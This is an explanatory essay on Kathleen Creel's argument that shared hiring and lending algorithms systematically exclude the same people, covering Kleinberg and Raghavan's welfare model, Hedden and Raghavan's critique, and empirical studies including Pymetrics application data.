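# Kathleen Creel on algorithmic monoculture as a systemic risk of AI

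## What algorithmic monoculture is, and how a better shared algorithm can make hiring worse

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose someone applies for work at five companies that all screen applications with the same algorithm, bought from one vendor. If it gives her a low score for one company, it will probably give her a low score for the other four, and no recruiter will open her file. If each company had used its own method, all five might still have rejected her, but each would have judged her separately. Researchers study how monoculture affects both the people being judged and the organisations that judge them.

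In *Q&A*, an interview with researchers for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Smith (2026) cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems to screen applicants, often from a limited set of vendors.

The best-known objection to monoculture comes from Kathleen Creel, an assistant professor at Northeastern University with a joint post in computer science and in the social sciences and humanities. She worked as a software engineer before taking a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science. Her faculty page, Northeastern University's *Kathleen (Katie) Creel*, includes these works on the subject:

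- 2021: *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (the journal version followed in 2022)
- 2022: *Picking on the Same Person*, with Rishi Bommasani, Ananya Kumar, Dan Jurafsky and Percy Liang, all computer scientists at Stanford University
- 2023: *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, with Connor Toups, Bommasani, Sarah Bana, Jurafsky and Liang
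- 2023: *Algorithmic Pluralism*, with Shomik Jain, Vinith Suriyakumar and Ashia Wilson (conference version 2024)
- 2024: *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, with Jain and Wilson
- 2025: *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, with Nathanael Jo, Wilson and Manish Raghavan
- 2026: *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, with Bommasani, Bana, Jurafsky and Liang

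### The same algorithm, or similar ones

Researchers use "monoculture" in a strict and a broader sense. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan use it to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) widened the term to cover systems that developers built in similar ways. Two screening tools from rival vendors count if the vendors trained them on the same data or started from the same foundation model (a model trained on broad data, which developers adapt to many tasks). Such component sharing is much more common in machine learning than sharing a whole system. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* treats the strict sense as the end point of a scale, since shared components can make firms' predictions correlated and a single third-party algorithm makes the correlation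 perfect.

Creel gives both senses of monoculture in Smith's interview. Either one algorithm dominates a sector or, in what she calls the weaker but more typical form, developers make algorithms in similar ways from similar data "such that they make similar decisions". That last clause makes similar decisions part of the definition. In the 2022 paper, the link between shared components and similar decisions was a hypothesis. No experiment could test that link if it were true by definition, so it is safer to define monoculture by how the algorithms are built.

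The disputed effect is called outcome homogenization, which means that the same people get the same result from every decision-maker more often than they would if the decisions were independent. It can happen without algorithms. Human hiring managers who share a prejudice, or who want the same kind of employee, will also tend to reject the same applicants. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that human managers vary. Companies have different needs, some are far more biased than others, and even managers with the same bias may pick different individuals. The worry is that monoculture removes this variation.

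The opposite arrangement is polyculture, in which different decision-makers use different algorithms. The terms come from farming, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against settling the question by that analogy. (Raghavan is the same Raghavan. He has now modelled a harm from monoculture, written a paper with Creel, and co-written the main critique of her position.)

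### Three meanings of "systemic"

Creel calls exclusion systemic when many decisions together deny a person access to most of the opportunities in an important area of life, such as work or credit. No employer can detect this from its own records, because detecting it requires tracking the same applicant across employers. It can happen even when every algorithm involved works exactly as its vendor intended.

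Financial regulators, by contrast, usually mean many institutions failing at once. This fits the farming analogy directly, with an outage or a market shock in place of the pest. A workshop report from OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, notes that the country's financial sector depends on a small group of AI suppliers, that language models trained on similar data are more likely to fail together, and that one supplier could become a single point of failure. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, has suggested indicators of how heavily finance depends on particular AI providers and how easily it could replace them.

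Systemic risk also has a technical meaning in European law. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The July 2026 amendments did not change this wording. Under *Article 51*, a model is classified as posing systemic risk through technical evaluation or a decision of the European Commission, with a presumption tied to the amount of computation used in training.

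A narrow résumé screener could reject the same people at every company in Europe and still pose no "systemic risk" in the Act's sense, since it is not a general-purpose model. The Act's mention of fundamental rights and the value chain might bring in a foundation model on which many screeners are built, but someone would have to argue for that reading. Creel's claim is about people and repeated decisions, and whether it is true does not depend on the legal category.

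### Kleinberg and Raghavan's model

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a more accurate shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times. The farming analogy suggests that such an algorithm improves decisions in normal times and does harm only in a rare disaster, when conditions change.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm instead relies on a ranking of the candidates that contains errors. A firm can produce its own private ranking (the paper imagines a human evaluator) or use the ranking of a single vendor, which is more accurate on average. The errors in the two firms' private rankings are independent, but if both firms use the vendor, they get the same ranking with the same errors.

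The firms then hire in random order. The first firm hires the top candidate on its list, the second hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list, and candidates accept any offer. Social welfare is the sum of the two firms' gains, measured as the total value of the two people hired.

The theorem rests on two conditions about how rankings go wrong:

- **Preference for the first position.** Draw two independent rankings of equal accuracy and keep only the cases where they disagree about who comes first. In those cases the first name on a list must still be worth more, on average, than the second name on the same list. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the values of the top two candidates on one list and $\sigma_1$ is the value of the top candidate on the other. This amounts to saying that a firm hiring second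 does better with a fresh ranking than with the list its rival has just used, if the two are equally accurate.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** A firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. A sloppier rival leaves better people behind.

Given both, the theorem is that for any accuracy of the private rankings, there is some higher accuracy of the shared ranking at which two things are true. Each firm gains by switching to the shared ranking whatever its rival does, but the two hires are worth less in total when both firms switch than when both keep their private rankings.

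The proof is easier to follow if we imagine a vendor slowly improving its shared ranking. At first the shared ranking is only as accurate as a private one, and a firm whose rival already uses it prefers to stay private. When the shared ranking is nearly perfect, the firm prefers to join. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well whether it joins its rival on the shared ranking or stays private. But a private firm does worse against a rival with the better ranking than against a private rival, which is the preference for weaker competition. So at this point of indifference, two firms that share the ranking do worse than two private firms would. If the algorithm then improves slightly, adopting it becomes strictly better for each firm, even though both would still do better if neither adopted it.

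Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer. Their argument doesn't depend on a shock. Hiring gets worse because the second hire now draws on no new information, even though the vendor's algorithm is as accurate as promised and more accurate than what it replaced. They add that such a loss could persist unnoticed for a long time, because nothing breaks down to reveal it.

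### A worked example

A small example, which follows the 2021 paper's rules but is not in it, shows the size of the effect. Candidates A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Under the Mallows model, a standard scheme, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ raised to the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order, so a smaller φ means a more accurate ranking. Private rankings have φ = 0.5 and the shared ranking has φ = 0.46. The paper uses the reciprocal of φ, so 0.5 here is 2 in the paper.

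| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, private | Probability, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Averaging over all the rankings, and over which firm happens to go first, gives each firm's expected gain:

| | Rival stays private | Rival uses shared ranking |
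|---|---|---|
| Firm stays private | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses shared ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

In either column the bottom number is larger, so each firm adopts the shared ranking. Each then gets 1.236, when each could have had 1.241, and their combined total falls from 2.483 to 2.472.

Under the shared ranking, the first hire improves on average from 1.429 to 1.472, but the second gets worse by a larger amount, from 1.054 to 1.000. If the first firm wrongly passes over A when rankings are private, the second firm may still hire A because it uses its own ranking, whereas a shared ranking that puts A last leads both firms to pass A over. A ends up without a job 12.7% of the time under the shared ranking and 11.6% under private ones, even though the shared ranking ranks A more accurately.

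In this example, with private rankings at φ = 0.5, the paradox appears only if the shared φ lies in a narrow range, between about 0.450 and 0.468. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, sharing it gives a better total than two private rankings, and if it is less accurate, the firms no longer both adopt it. The best total, about 2.51, comes when one firm uses the shared ranking and the other uses its private one.

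### How large the loss can be

A drop of half a percent is small, and so are the drops in the paper's own cases. In one, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, welfare falls by roughly 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 when it could have had 0.552.

The conditions do not always hold, either. They hold for every Mallows model, but that model assumes the chance of ranking two candidates in the wrong order doesn't depend on how far apart they are in value, so Kleinberg and Raghavan advise some caution about it. If rankings instead arise from true values plus random noise, their proof covers only three candidates and two common kinds of noise. With fifteen candidates, one of those kinds can reverse the result, so that a firm does better using its rival's list. Under another standard model, Plackett–Luce, which fills each place on the list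 by a fresh draw weighted towards better candidates, sharing makes no difference, because once the rival has hired the first name on a shared list, the second is as good as the first remaining name on a new one.

The 2021 paper left open how bad the outcome could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bounded this for any number of firms. When every firm freely picks the ranking method that suits it best, the firms reach at least half the best total that any assignment of methods could achieve. In the worked example, the best total is about 1.014 times the total the firms reach.

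The bound requires that candidates' values are never negative and that rankings are "stochastically consistent", meaning that for any two candidates, with everyone else's place held fixed, the ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead of the worse one as the reverse. Mallows rankings satisfy this second condition.

The loss comes closest to the bound of a factor of two when all the firms are stuck on one shared algorithm but would do better if they all switched to another, so that loss comes from self-interested choice and not from sharing as such. The guarantee weakens when the rankings carry a systematic bias. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues show that with arbitrary rankings the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, and they cite bias in language models as a reason to care about the inconsistent case. For markets that fit the model, they conclude that monoculture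 seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

"Welfare" here means the firms' welfare. One of the three candidates in the example goes without a job whichever rankings the firms use, and the totals don't include that person's loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that a shared algorithm might lock particular applicants out of a market, and call this a significant concern, but they set out to measure the effect on firms. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues note that the earlier model considers harms to decision-makers, while theirs centres on the people subject to the decisions. Creel is concerned with whether the next twenty firms will also pass over the candidate these two rejected, and what could justify that to that candidate.

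## Creel's argument about exclusion, and the case against it

Creel first answered that question in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), written with Deborah Hellman. People often complain that algorithms make arbitrary decisions. Creel and Hellman agree that something is wrong in these cases, but they think the problem isn't the arbitrariness.

They consider several meanings of "arbitrary". It might mean unpredictable, or bound by no rule, though an algorithm does follow rules. They settle on a third meaning: a way of selecting people is arbitrary if the evidence suggests that it serves the selector's own aims badly. A bank that wants to make money acts arbitrarily if it picks borrowers by a method that it should expect to lose money. One mistake doesn't make a method arbitrary, since every method makes some. From there the argument goes like this:

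1. A single arbitrary decision wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people in purple shoelaces will hire badly, but she has no duty to applicants to look after her own interests well. (She can wrong them in other ways, for instance by breaking a promise about the criteria or by discriminating on race.)
2. Human managers have different quirks, so an applicant who falls foul of one can try the next. An algorithm that replaces a thousand managers applies the same quirks a thousand times, and rival algorithms trained on the same data may share them.
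3. Such quirks are likely, because machine learning models pick up accidents in their data. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a training set all happened to be terrible employees. (Williams is where Creel took her own first degree.) The model might then reject Williams graduates at every firm that uses it.
4. It is a serious harm to lose access to most of the opportunities in an important area of life.
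5. A harm of that size needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even serve the firms that use it.
6. A rational rule has some justification, because it helps those firms. If the exclusion is severe enough, that may still fall short.
7. None of this depends on race, sex or any other protected characteristic. A tool can meet a standard test of group fairness and still misjudge the same individual again and again. Creel and Hellman call such a person an "algorithmic Job".

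They conclude that remedies should aim at the repetition, whether or not the rule is arbitrary.

At least one case of this kind is well known. Hedden and Raghavan retell it from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. One employer after another rejected Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

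Creel and Hellman say that they do not argue for step 4, which would take an article or a book of its own. They only point out that such exclusion would be objectionable under many moral theories, including those based on capabilities, autonomy and the position of the worst off. Creel tries to provide the missing argument in later work.

### What an excluded person can complain of

In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues, including Creel, drew on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's relational egalitarianism, which holds that people in a just society relate to one another as equals. On this view, employers may rank candidates, and employers in the same sector will often agree, but the same ranking should not dominate a whole sector or territory so consistently that some people get no work at all. Those people lose their choice of occupation, and everyone else may come to see them as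 a lower class. On this account, a single refusal does not harm a person who has enough other options, and the harm occurs when they are refused everywhere. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues allow that losing most opportunities may sometimes be enough.

The same paper concedes that some people are bound to be rejected by every employer if there are more candidates than jobs, and that some people deserve rejection everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam.

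Creel also made a simpler complaint at the time in a profile, Stanford HAI's *Kathleen Creel* (2022): if the risk falls on the same people repeatedly, "that's deeply unfair". In the abstract of her March 2025 talk at MIT, MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), she asks whether it is unfair to let an algorithm's quirks consistently exclude "a small number of people", and whether the unfairness depends on bias. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* had already argued that it does not depend on bias.

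Creel has given talks called "Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion" since October 2022, and a manuscript of the same name gives the complaint a new basis. The main source for what the manuscript argues is Hedden and Raghavan, who quote it to criticise it, though they also thank Creel for comments on their paper.

The new basis for Creel's argument is contractualism, a theory from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Roughly, a system is unfair if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that the people whom monoculture excludes could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion rather than merely move it to other people. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

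Creel has in mind résumé screening, where software decides which applications a recruiter sees. She defines a "chance" at a job as a score that guarantees human consideration, so an applicant who fails every firm's screen has had no chance. Contractualism suits this subject better than Anderson's theory because an algorithm's quirks may exclude too few people to form a visible lower class, but a contractualist can consider the complaint of a single person.

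### Hedden and Raghavan's case

The underlying intuition is that under monoculture, if one firm rejects you, they all will. Hedden and Raghavan think this is wrong even if every firm uses the same ranking. If the firms hire one after another, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the first firm hires the top candidate, and the runner-up it rejected is then at the top of the second firm's list. If there are five jobs, five people get them, however many algorithms the firms use.

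They draw on Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), which models a large market with more candidates than jobs. Each algorithm's score for a candidate is the candidate's true value plus a random error. Candidates have their own preferences among firms. The market settles into a stable matching, meaning that no firm and candidate would both prefer each other to their current matches. In effect, each firm sets a cutoff, makes an offer to everyone who scores above it, and loses those who prefer another offer. The cutoffs settle where every firm exactly fills its jobs.

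Using more algorithms doesn't create more jobs, because the firms raise their cutoffs. Suppose ten firms together have jobs for 10% of the candidates, and scores are random, spread evenly from 0 to 1. (This illustration is not in the paper.) If the firms share one score, the cutoff is 0.90. If they use ten independent scores, each candidate gets ten tries, and a cutoff of 0.90 would let in far too many people, so the firms raise it to about 0.99. Each candidate's chance of getting a job is 10% in both cases.

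Peng and Garg find that monoculture even makes applicants better off overall in this model, because anyone above the shared cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best. The number of applications a person can send also matters less, and Hedden and Raghavan note that people who can send more tend to be wealthier. But firms hire weaker candidates under monoculture. As the number of firms grows, those with independent algorithms come close to hiring only the best people, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Otherwise, they end up doing no better than a lottery.

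Hedden and Raghavan add a small example in which a candidate's risk of getting no job is the same whether or not the firms share a ranking. There are three candidates and two firms, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible rankings, and candidate C gets no job in the two that put C last, a risk of one in three. If the firms rank separately, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C gets no job if the first firm prefers someone else and the second firm prefers the other remaining candidate to C, which happens in 12 pairs, also one in three.

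The same holds for groups, as long as we know nothing about the algorithms. If each algorithm ranks every member of some group at the bottom, monoculture will certainly shut a group out, while polyculture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture never shuts out a whole group, but polyculture still could by accident. They add that bias may be easier to find and fix when there is only one algorithm to inspect.

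They also reject Creel's definition of a chance. They argue that an applicant had a chance before the software screened her out, just as a team that misses the playoffs began the season with a chance at the championship. Passing the screen, they say, does little for someone who doesn't get the job, especially if she never hears that she passed. They think we should count jobs, though they grant that passing might give her confidence or some interview practice, and that human consideration might be good in itself, a question on which Creel is officially neutral.

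Perhaps monoculture is unfair because it gives some people no chance and others a certainty. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should get equal chances of it, and those with slightly weaker claims slightly smaller chances, not zero. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates have unequal claims because they differ in merit, and that fairness may mean giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, a certainty can be fairer than a lottery. If two people's fair chances are 90% and 10%, giving the first person the job is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

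The remaining worry is that monoculture keeps the same people out of work year after year, but polyculture can do this too. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still out of work. Under a shared ranking, whenever a different candidate is ranked last, a different person goes without a job. Hedden and Raghavan grant that who gets hired under polyculture can depend on the order in which firms hire, which may vary from year to year. But in their three-candidate example, swapping the order changes who goes jobless in only 6 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings (they don't give this count themselves).

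### Interviews and years

An example that includes both interviews and jobs, which neither side uses, helps show how much of Creel's argument holds up. A hundred people apply to five firms, and each firm interviews 20 of them and hires one. If the firms share a ranking, they all interview the same 20 people, and the other 80 get no interviews. If each firm instead picks its 20 independently and at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

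| | Shared ranking | Independent random picks |
|---|---|---|
| People who get at least one interview | 20 | about 67 |
| Interviews per person interviewed | 5 | about 1.5 |
| Share of those interviewed who get a job | 25% | about 7% |
| People without a job | 95 | 95 |

By Creel's definition, 80 people have no chance under the shared ranking, and about 33 have none under independent picks. Hedden and Raghavan could reply that independent picks spread the same hundred interviews over more people, so each person interviewed has a much smaller chance of a job. Real screening tools' picks are somewhat correlated, so between 20 and 67 people would probably get interviews.

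The example also shows a weakness in the contractualist argument. Creel needs an alternative that reduces exclusion rather than shifting it to other people. Independent screening does this if exclusion means getting no interview. But if exclusion means getting no job this year, no screening method can reduce it, because each job one person gains is a job someone else loses.

She has a better reply if we look at more than one year. Suppose each job lasts a year and the same ranking fills the five jobs ten years running. Then 95 people never work. If the firms instead draw a new ranking at random each year, about 60 people never work, though 95 are still jobless in any given year. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints rather than adding them up, and someone who goes ten years without work has a much stronger complaint than someone who goes one. Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 hiring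 study also cites research showing that long unemployment can run down people's savings and health and make later interviews less likely.

Hedden and Raghavan mention that the manuscript discusses inequality over time, so Creel may well make a similar argument, though the numbers here are not hers. But this is a stronger argument against rankings that never change than against shared ones, because firms could share a ranking that changes every year.

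### When the number of opportunities can change

Hedden and Raghavan mostly discuss fully automated hiring, in which algorithms rank every candidate. They reason that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly benign, milder forms probably are too. That doesn't quite follow, because although their model makes firms agree more than real firms do, it leaves out the screening stage, where Creel thinks the harm occurs.

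A screen doesn't have to pass a fixed number of people. Pymetrics, the vendor in the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, and on average 41.8% of applications fell short. If five models each rejected applicants at that rate, about 1% of applicants would fail all five if the models' decisions were independent, and about 42% would if the models were identical.

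Hedden and Raghavan do consider fixed thresholds. They say that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, there would have to be more jobs under polyculture than under monoculture, and we have no reason to expect that. This is a good answer about hiring, but firms can recommend more people without hiring more. Creel replies in the 2026 study that someone who applies to two employers may reasonably expect two separate evaluations and therefore two chances. But the study has no data on who was hired, so it can't show that anyone missed out on a job because they weren't recommended.

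Monoculture could also leave jobs empty. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge in a footnote that if firms all pursue the same candidates, some of their searches may fail. They cite a 2025 paper by Jackie Baek, Hamsa Bastani and Shihan Chen on how firms might avoid this.

In the example above, five firms with a shared ranking might all make their first offer to the same person. She accepts one, and four jobs stay open. If each firm's favourite were an independent random pick from the hundred, the first round would fill about 4.9 of the five jobs on average. Firms with a shared ranking would also fill all five jobs by the fifth round, so they end up with more unfilled jobs only if some of them give up early. Hedden and Raghavan call this a small caveat. They may be right, but how much it matters depends on delays in hiring, which their models leave out.

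In some areas the number of opportunities isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They treat loans and college places like jobs, on the grounds that lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

This seems right for colleges and less so for loans. A bank that wrongly turns down a sound borrower may simply lend less. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound borrowers. If they all make the same mistakes, 10% of sound borrowers can't get a loan from any of them, compared with 1 in 100,000 if their mistakes are independent. As long as the banks have money to spare, nobody else gains from those refusals. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* treats lending and hiring alike and doesn't make this point, but its argument is stronger for lending, where it doesn't depend on any premise about the value of having a person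 look at an application.

### Where the two sides still disagree

In hiring, a lot depends on whether having a person consider your application is worth anything if you don't get the job. Hedden and Raghavan think it is usually worth little, and their argument is stronger for a single round of hiring. Creel could reply that applicants are owed serious human consideration even if it changes nothing, but she would then have to give up her neutrality on whether such consideration is good in itself.

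Whether the number of opportunities is fixed depends on the market. It is roughly fixed for college places, and for jobs if firms keep searching until they hire someone. A screening tool with a set cutoff can recommend everyone who meets it, so the number of recommendations is not fixed, and perhaps the amount of credit isn't either.

The two sides also disagree about whether it matters who is excluded or only how many people are. In the previous section's worked example, one of the three candidates always goes jobless, whether the ranking is shared or private. If the shared ranking is exactly as accurate as the private ones, that candidate is the best of the three 14.3% of the time under the shared ranking and 11.6% of the time under private ones.

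Merit matters less when candidates are nearly equal. Creel and Hellman imagine two equally accurate models, one that rejects Alice and another that rejects Juan, though both are equally well qualified. If every firm uses the first model, Juan gets every interview and Alice gets none. Hedden and Raghavan's point about certainties and lotteries holds when the candidates' fair chances are 90% and 10%, but when those chances are more even than 75% and 25%, a coin toss is closer to fair than a certainty. Only data can show how often candidates are this close and how often firms' systems all reject the same well-qualified person.

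## Evidence that shared systems reject the same people

To find out whether different organisations' systems reject the same people, researchers need to know how much overlap chance alone would produce. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure for this. It takes the share of people who fail with every decision-maker and divides it by the share who would do so if all the decisions were independent:

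$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{a person fails with all } k \text{ decision-makers})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

Here $f_1$ is the share of people who fail with the first decision-maker, and so on. The denominator is the share who would fail with every decision-maker if the decisions were independent. Suppose two firms each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions were independent, 25% of people would be rejected by both. If the firms share one model, they reject the same half, so 50% are rejected by both and H is 2. An H of 1 means there is no more overlap than chance would give.

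H can be very large even when very few people are affected. If five firms share a model that rejects 10% of applicants, H is 10,000, so it should be read alongside the percentage of applicants rejected by every firm.

When a decision has a right answer, researchers count mistakes as failures. Hiring decisions usually don't have one, so researchers count every rejection as a failure, whether or not it was deserved.

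### Early experiments, 2022

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test their hypothesis that systems with shared components fail the same people. They trained three models on US census data to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version they trained all three models on the same people's records, and in the other they trained each on a separate random sample. They ran a similar test on 1,000 German credit records.

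Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records, though the gap closed as the samples grew. The two sets of models had almost the same error rates, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, H was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. This fits Creel's view that systems can repeatedly misjudge a person without misjudging any group that person belongs to.

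Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. The team trained some models from scratch to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They built others on CLIP, a foundation model for images, either by adding a simple classifier to it ("probing") or by adjusting all its parameters ("fine-tuning"). The models trained from scratch had the most overlap in their failures, though the team had expected them to have the least. They guess that models trained only on the celebrity photographs all picked up the quirks of that collection, while CLIP had learned from a much larger set of images. As they had predicted, probing produced more overlap than fine-tuning, for text as well as images.

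These experiments differ from hiring, where employers all make the same kind of decision. The models in each test had different tasks, so a person who "failed everywhere" might be someone whose job, income and insurance status were all predicted incorrectly.

### Commercial systems, 2023

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems that do the same task. It used an existing audit, run from 2020 to 2022, of products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit covered three systems for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, spoken commands, and the sentiment of a text. In all eleven datasets, all three systems failed on the same item more often than the baseline predicted.

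The table shows three of the datasets. The expected rates and H are calculated here from the published failure rates.

| Dataset | Failure rates of the three systems | Expected to fail with all three | Failed with all three | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken commands) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | about 5 |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | about 22 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

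H varies a lot, mainly because the systems in the last row make few errors. The overlap varies much less. In each row, 50% to 60% of the best system's errors were on items that both other systems also got wrong.

Improving the models did little to reduce these shared failures. When a system improved from one year to the next, only 10% of its gains on average were on items that both rivals got wrong, though these made up 27% of the items on which it could have improved. Between 2020 and 2021, for example, Amazon's sentiment system started getting 78 such items in WAIMAI right, but it began to fail on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong.

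Toups and colleagues couldn't see how the companies had built these systems, so they couldn't test whether shared components were responsible. The systems may have failed together because some items are harder than others. The researchers found some support for this, since all three systems failed more often on faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about. But the systems also failed together on some faces that people found easy. Difficulty could explain the whole pattern only if about a quarter of items were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as the average, which the researchers consider quite extreme.

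They also compared two medical AI models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsies to determine the right answer. Within each pair, the two made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. Where both dermatologists were right, the models' shared failures fell to about the baseline, which again suggests that difficulty matters. The models' rate of shared failure was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest, while the dermatologists' overlap didn't vary significantly with skin tone.

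### Four million job applications

Creel, Bommasani and their co-authors then obtained data from actual hiring for their 2026 study. Pymetrics gave them records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applications date from 2018 to 2022, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026).

Pymetrics assesses job applicants using short online games instead of résumés. In one game, applicants pop balloons to measure their appetite for risk. A model trained on the employer's current staff in the same role scores the results, and Pymetrics then decides whether to recommend the applicant. Recommended applicants join the pool that a human recruiter considers.

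Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Systemic rejection was more common than it would be if positions rejected people independently, however many applications people sent. The researchers calculated this baseline from each position's own rejection rate. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected people at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people would get no recommendation from four applications and about 0.02% would get none from ten.

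These percentages represent very different numbers of people. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position, so their results can't show overlap. Some 35,700 people sent exactly four applications, so the 10% figure represents about 3,600 people. Only 522 people sent exactly ten, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people, a small group but still far more than chance would produce.

Most of the overlap came from different models rejecting the same person. The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, but very few people applied to two companies that shared one. One likely reason for the overlap is that a single vendor, Pymetrics, built all the models in similar ways. Another is that applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, and Pymetrics reuses the results in the meantime, so one bad session can affect every application they make in that period.

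Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, writes that an applicant to two Pymetrics clients gets the same score twice. That is true only if the clients share a model. Otherwise two models score the same game results, perhaps differently. (Harver, which owns Pymetrics, did not respond to his request for comment.)

This makes the result harder to interpret as evidence about monoculture. Even models with no shared components might agree if they all relied on the same error-prone measurement of a person. The researchers also counted positions rather than employers, so the figures appear to include people who applied several times to one company. Pymetrics used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions, and a company rejecting the same person for four similar jobs would not be surprising.

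### Applying more widely

The researchers also tested whether people could escape systemic rejection by applying for more jobs. Because the models always give the same output for the same input, Pymetrics could score people for jobs they had never applied for. It ran 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, 939 of whom had usable results.

In this sample, at least, no one was rejected by every Pymetrics model. Even the applicant with the fewest recommendations got 52, or about 11%.

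Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers narrowed each person's options to models that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually faced, an average of 145 models per person, and drew from these at random. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. With 939 people, 0.1% is less than one person, so the 25 depends heavily on a few people with very low scores. Someone whom only 11% of the models would recommend has roughly a one in three chance of being rejected by all ten of ten randomly chosen models, and about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 of 25.

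### Bad luck or weak applications?

The study has no measure of how good the applicants were. Some people may get no recommendations because they would do badly at every job they apply for, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits what their finding on overlap can show.

Fairly ordinary differences between people could produce much of the excess. Suppose half of applicants have a 67% chance of rejection at each position, the other half have a 17% chance, and decisions are otherwise independent. The average rejection rate is then 42%, and 10% of people who apply to four positions are rejected from all of them. Both figures match the data. For people who apply to ten positions, the same assumptions give about 0.9%, well below the observed 4%, though the 522 people who applied to that many may be unusual. The rejection figures would be the same whether the first half were weaker candidates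 or good candidates whose play the models scored wrongly.

The researchers' best evidence against the innocent explanation is a comparison with an earlier experiment. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which led to a callback. Creel and her co-authors treated applications as coming from the same person if they shared a name, race, gender and certain other traits. They found no significant excess of systemic rejection. The observed rate was 28.9% at four applications, compared with a baseline of 33.3%, and 3.2% at ten, compared with 6.4%.

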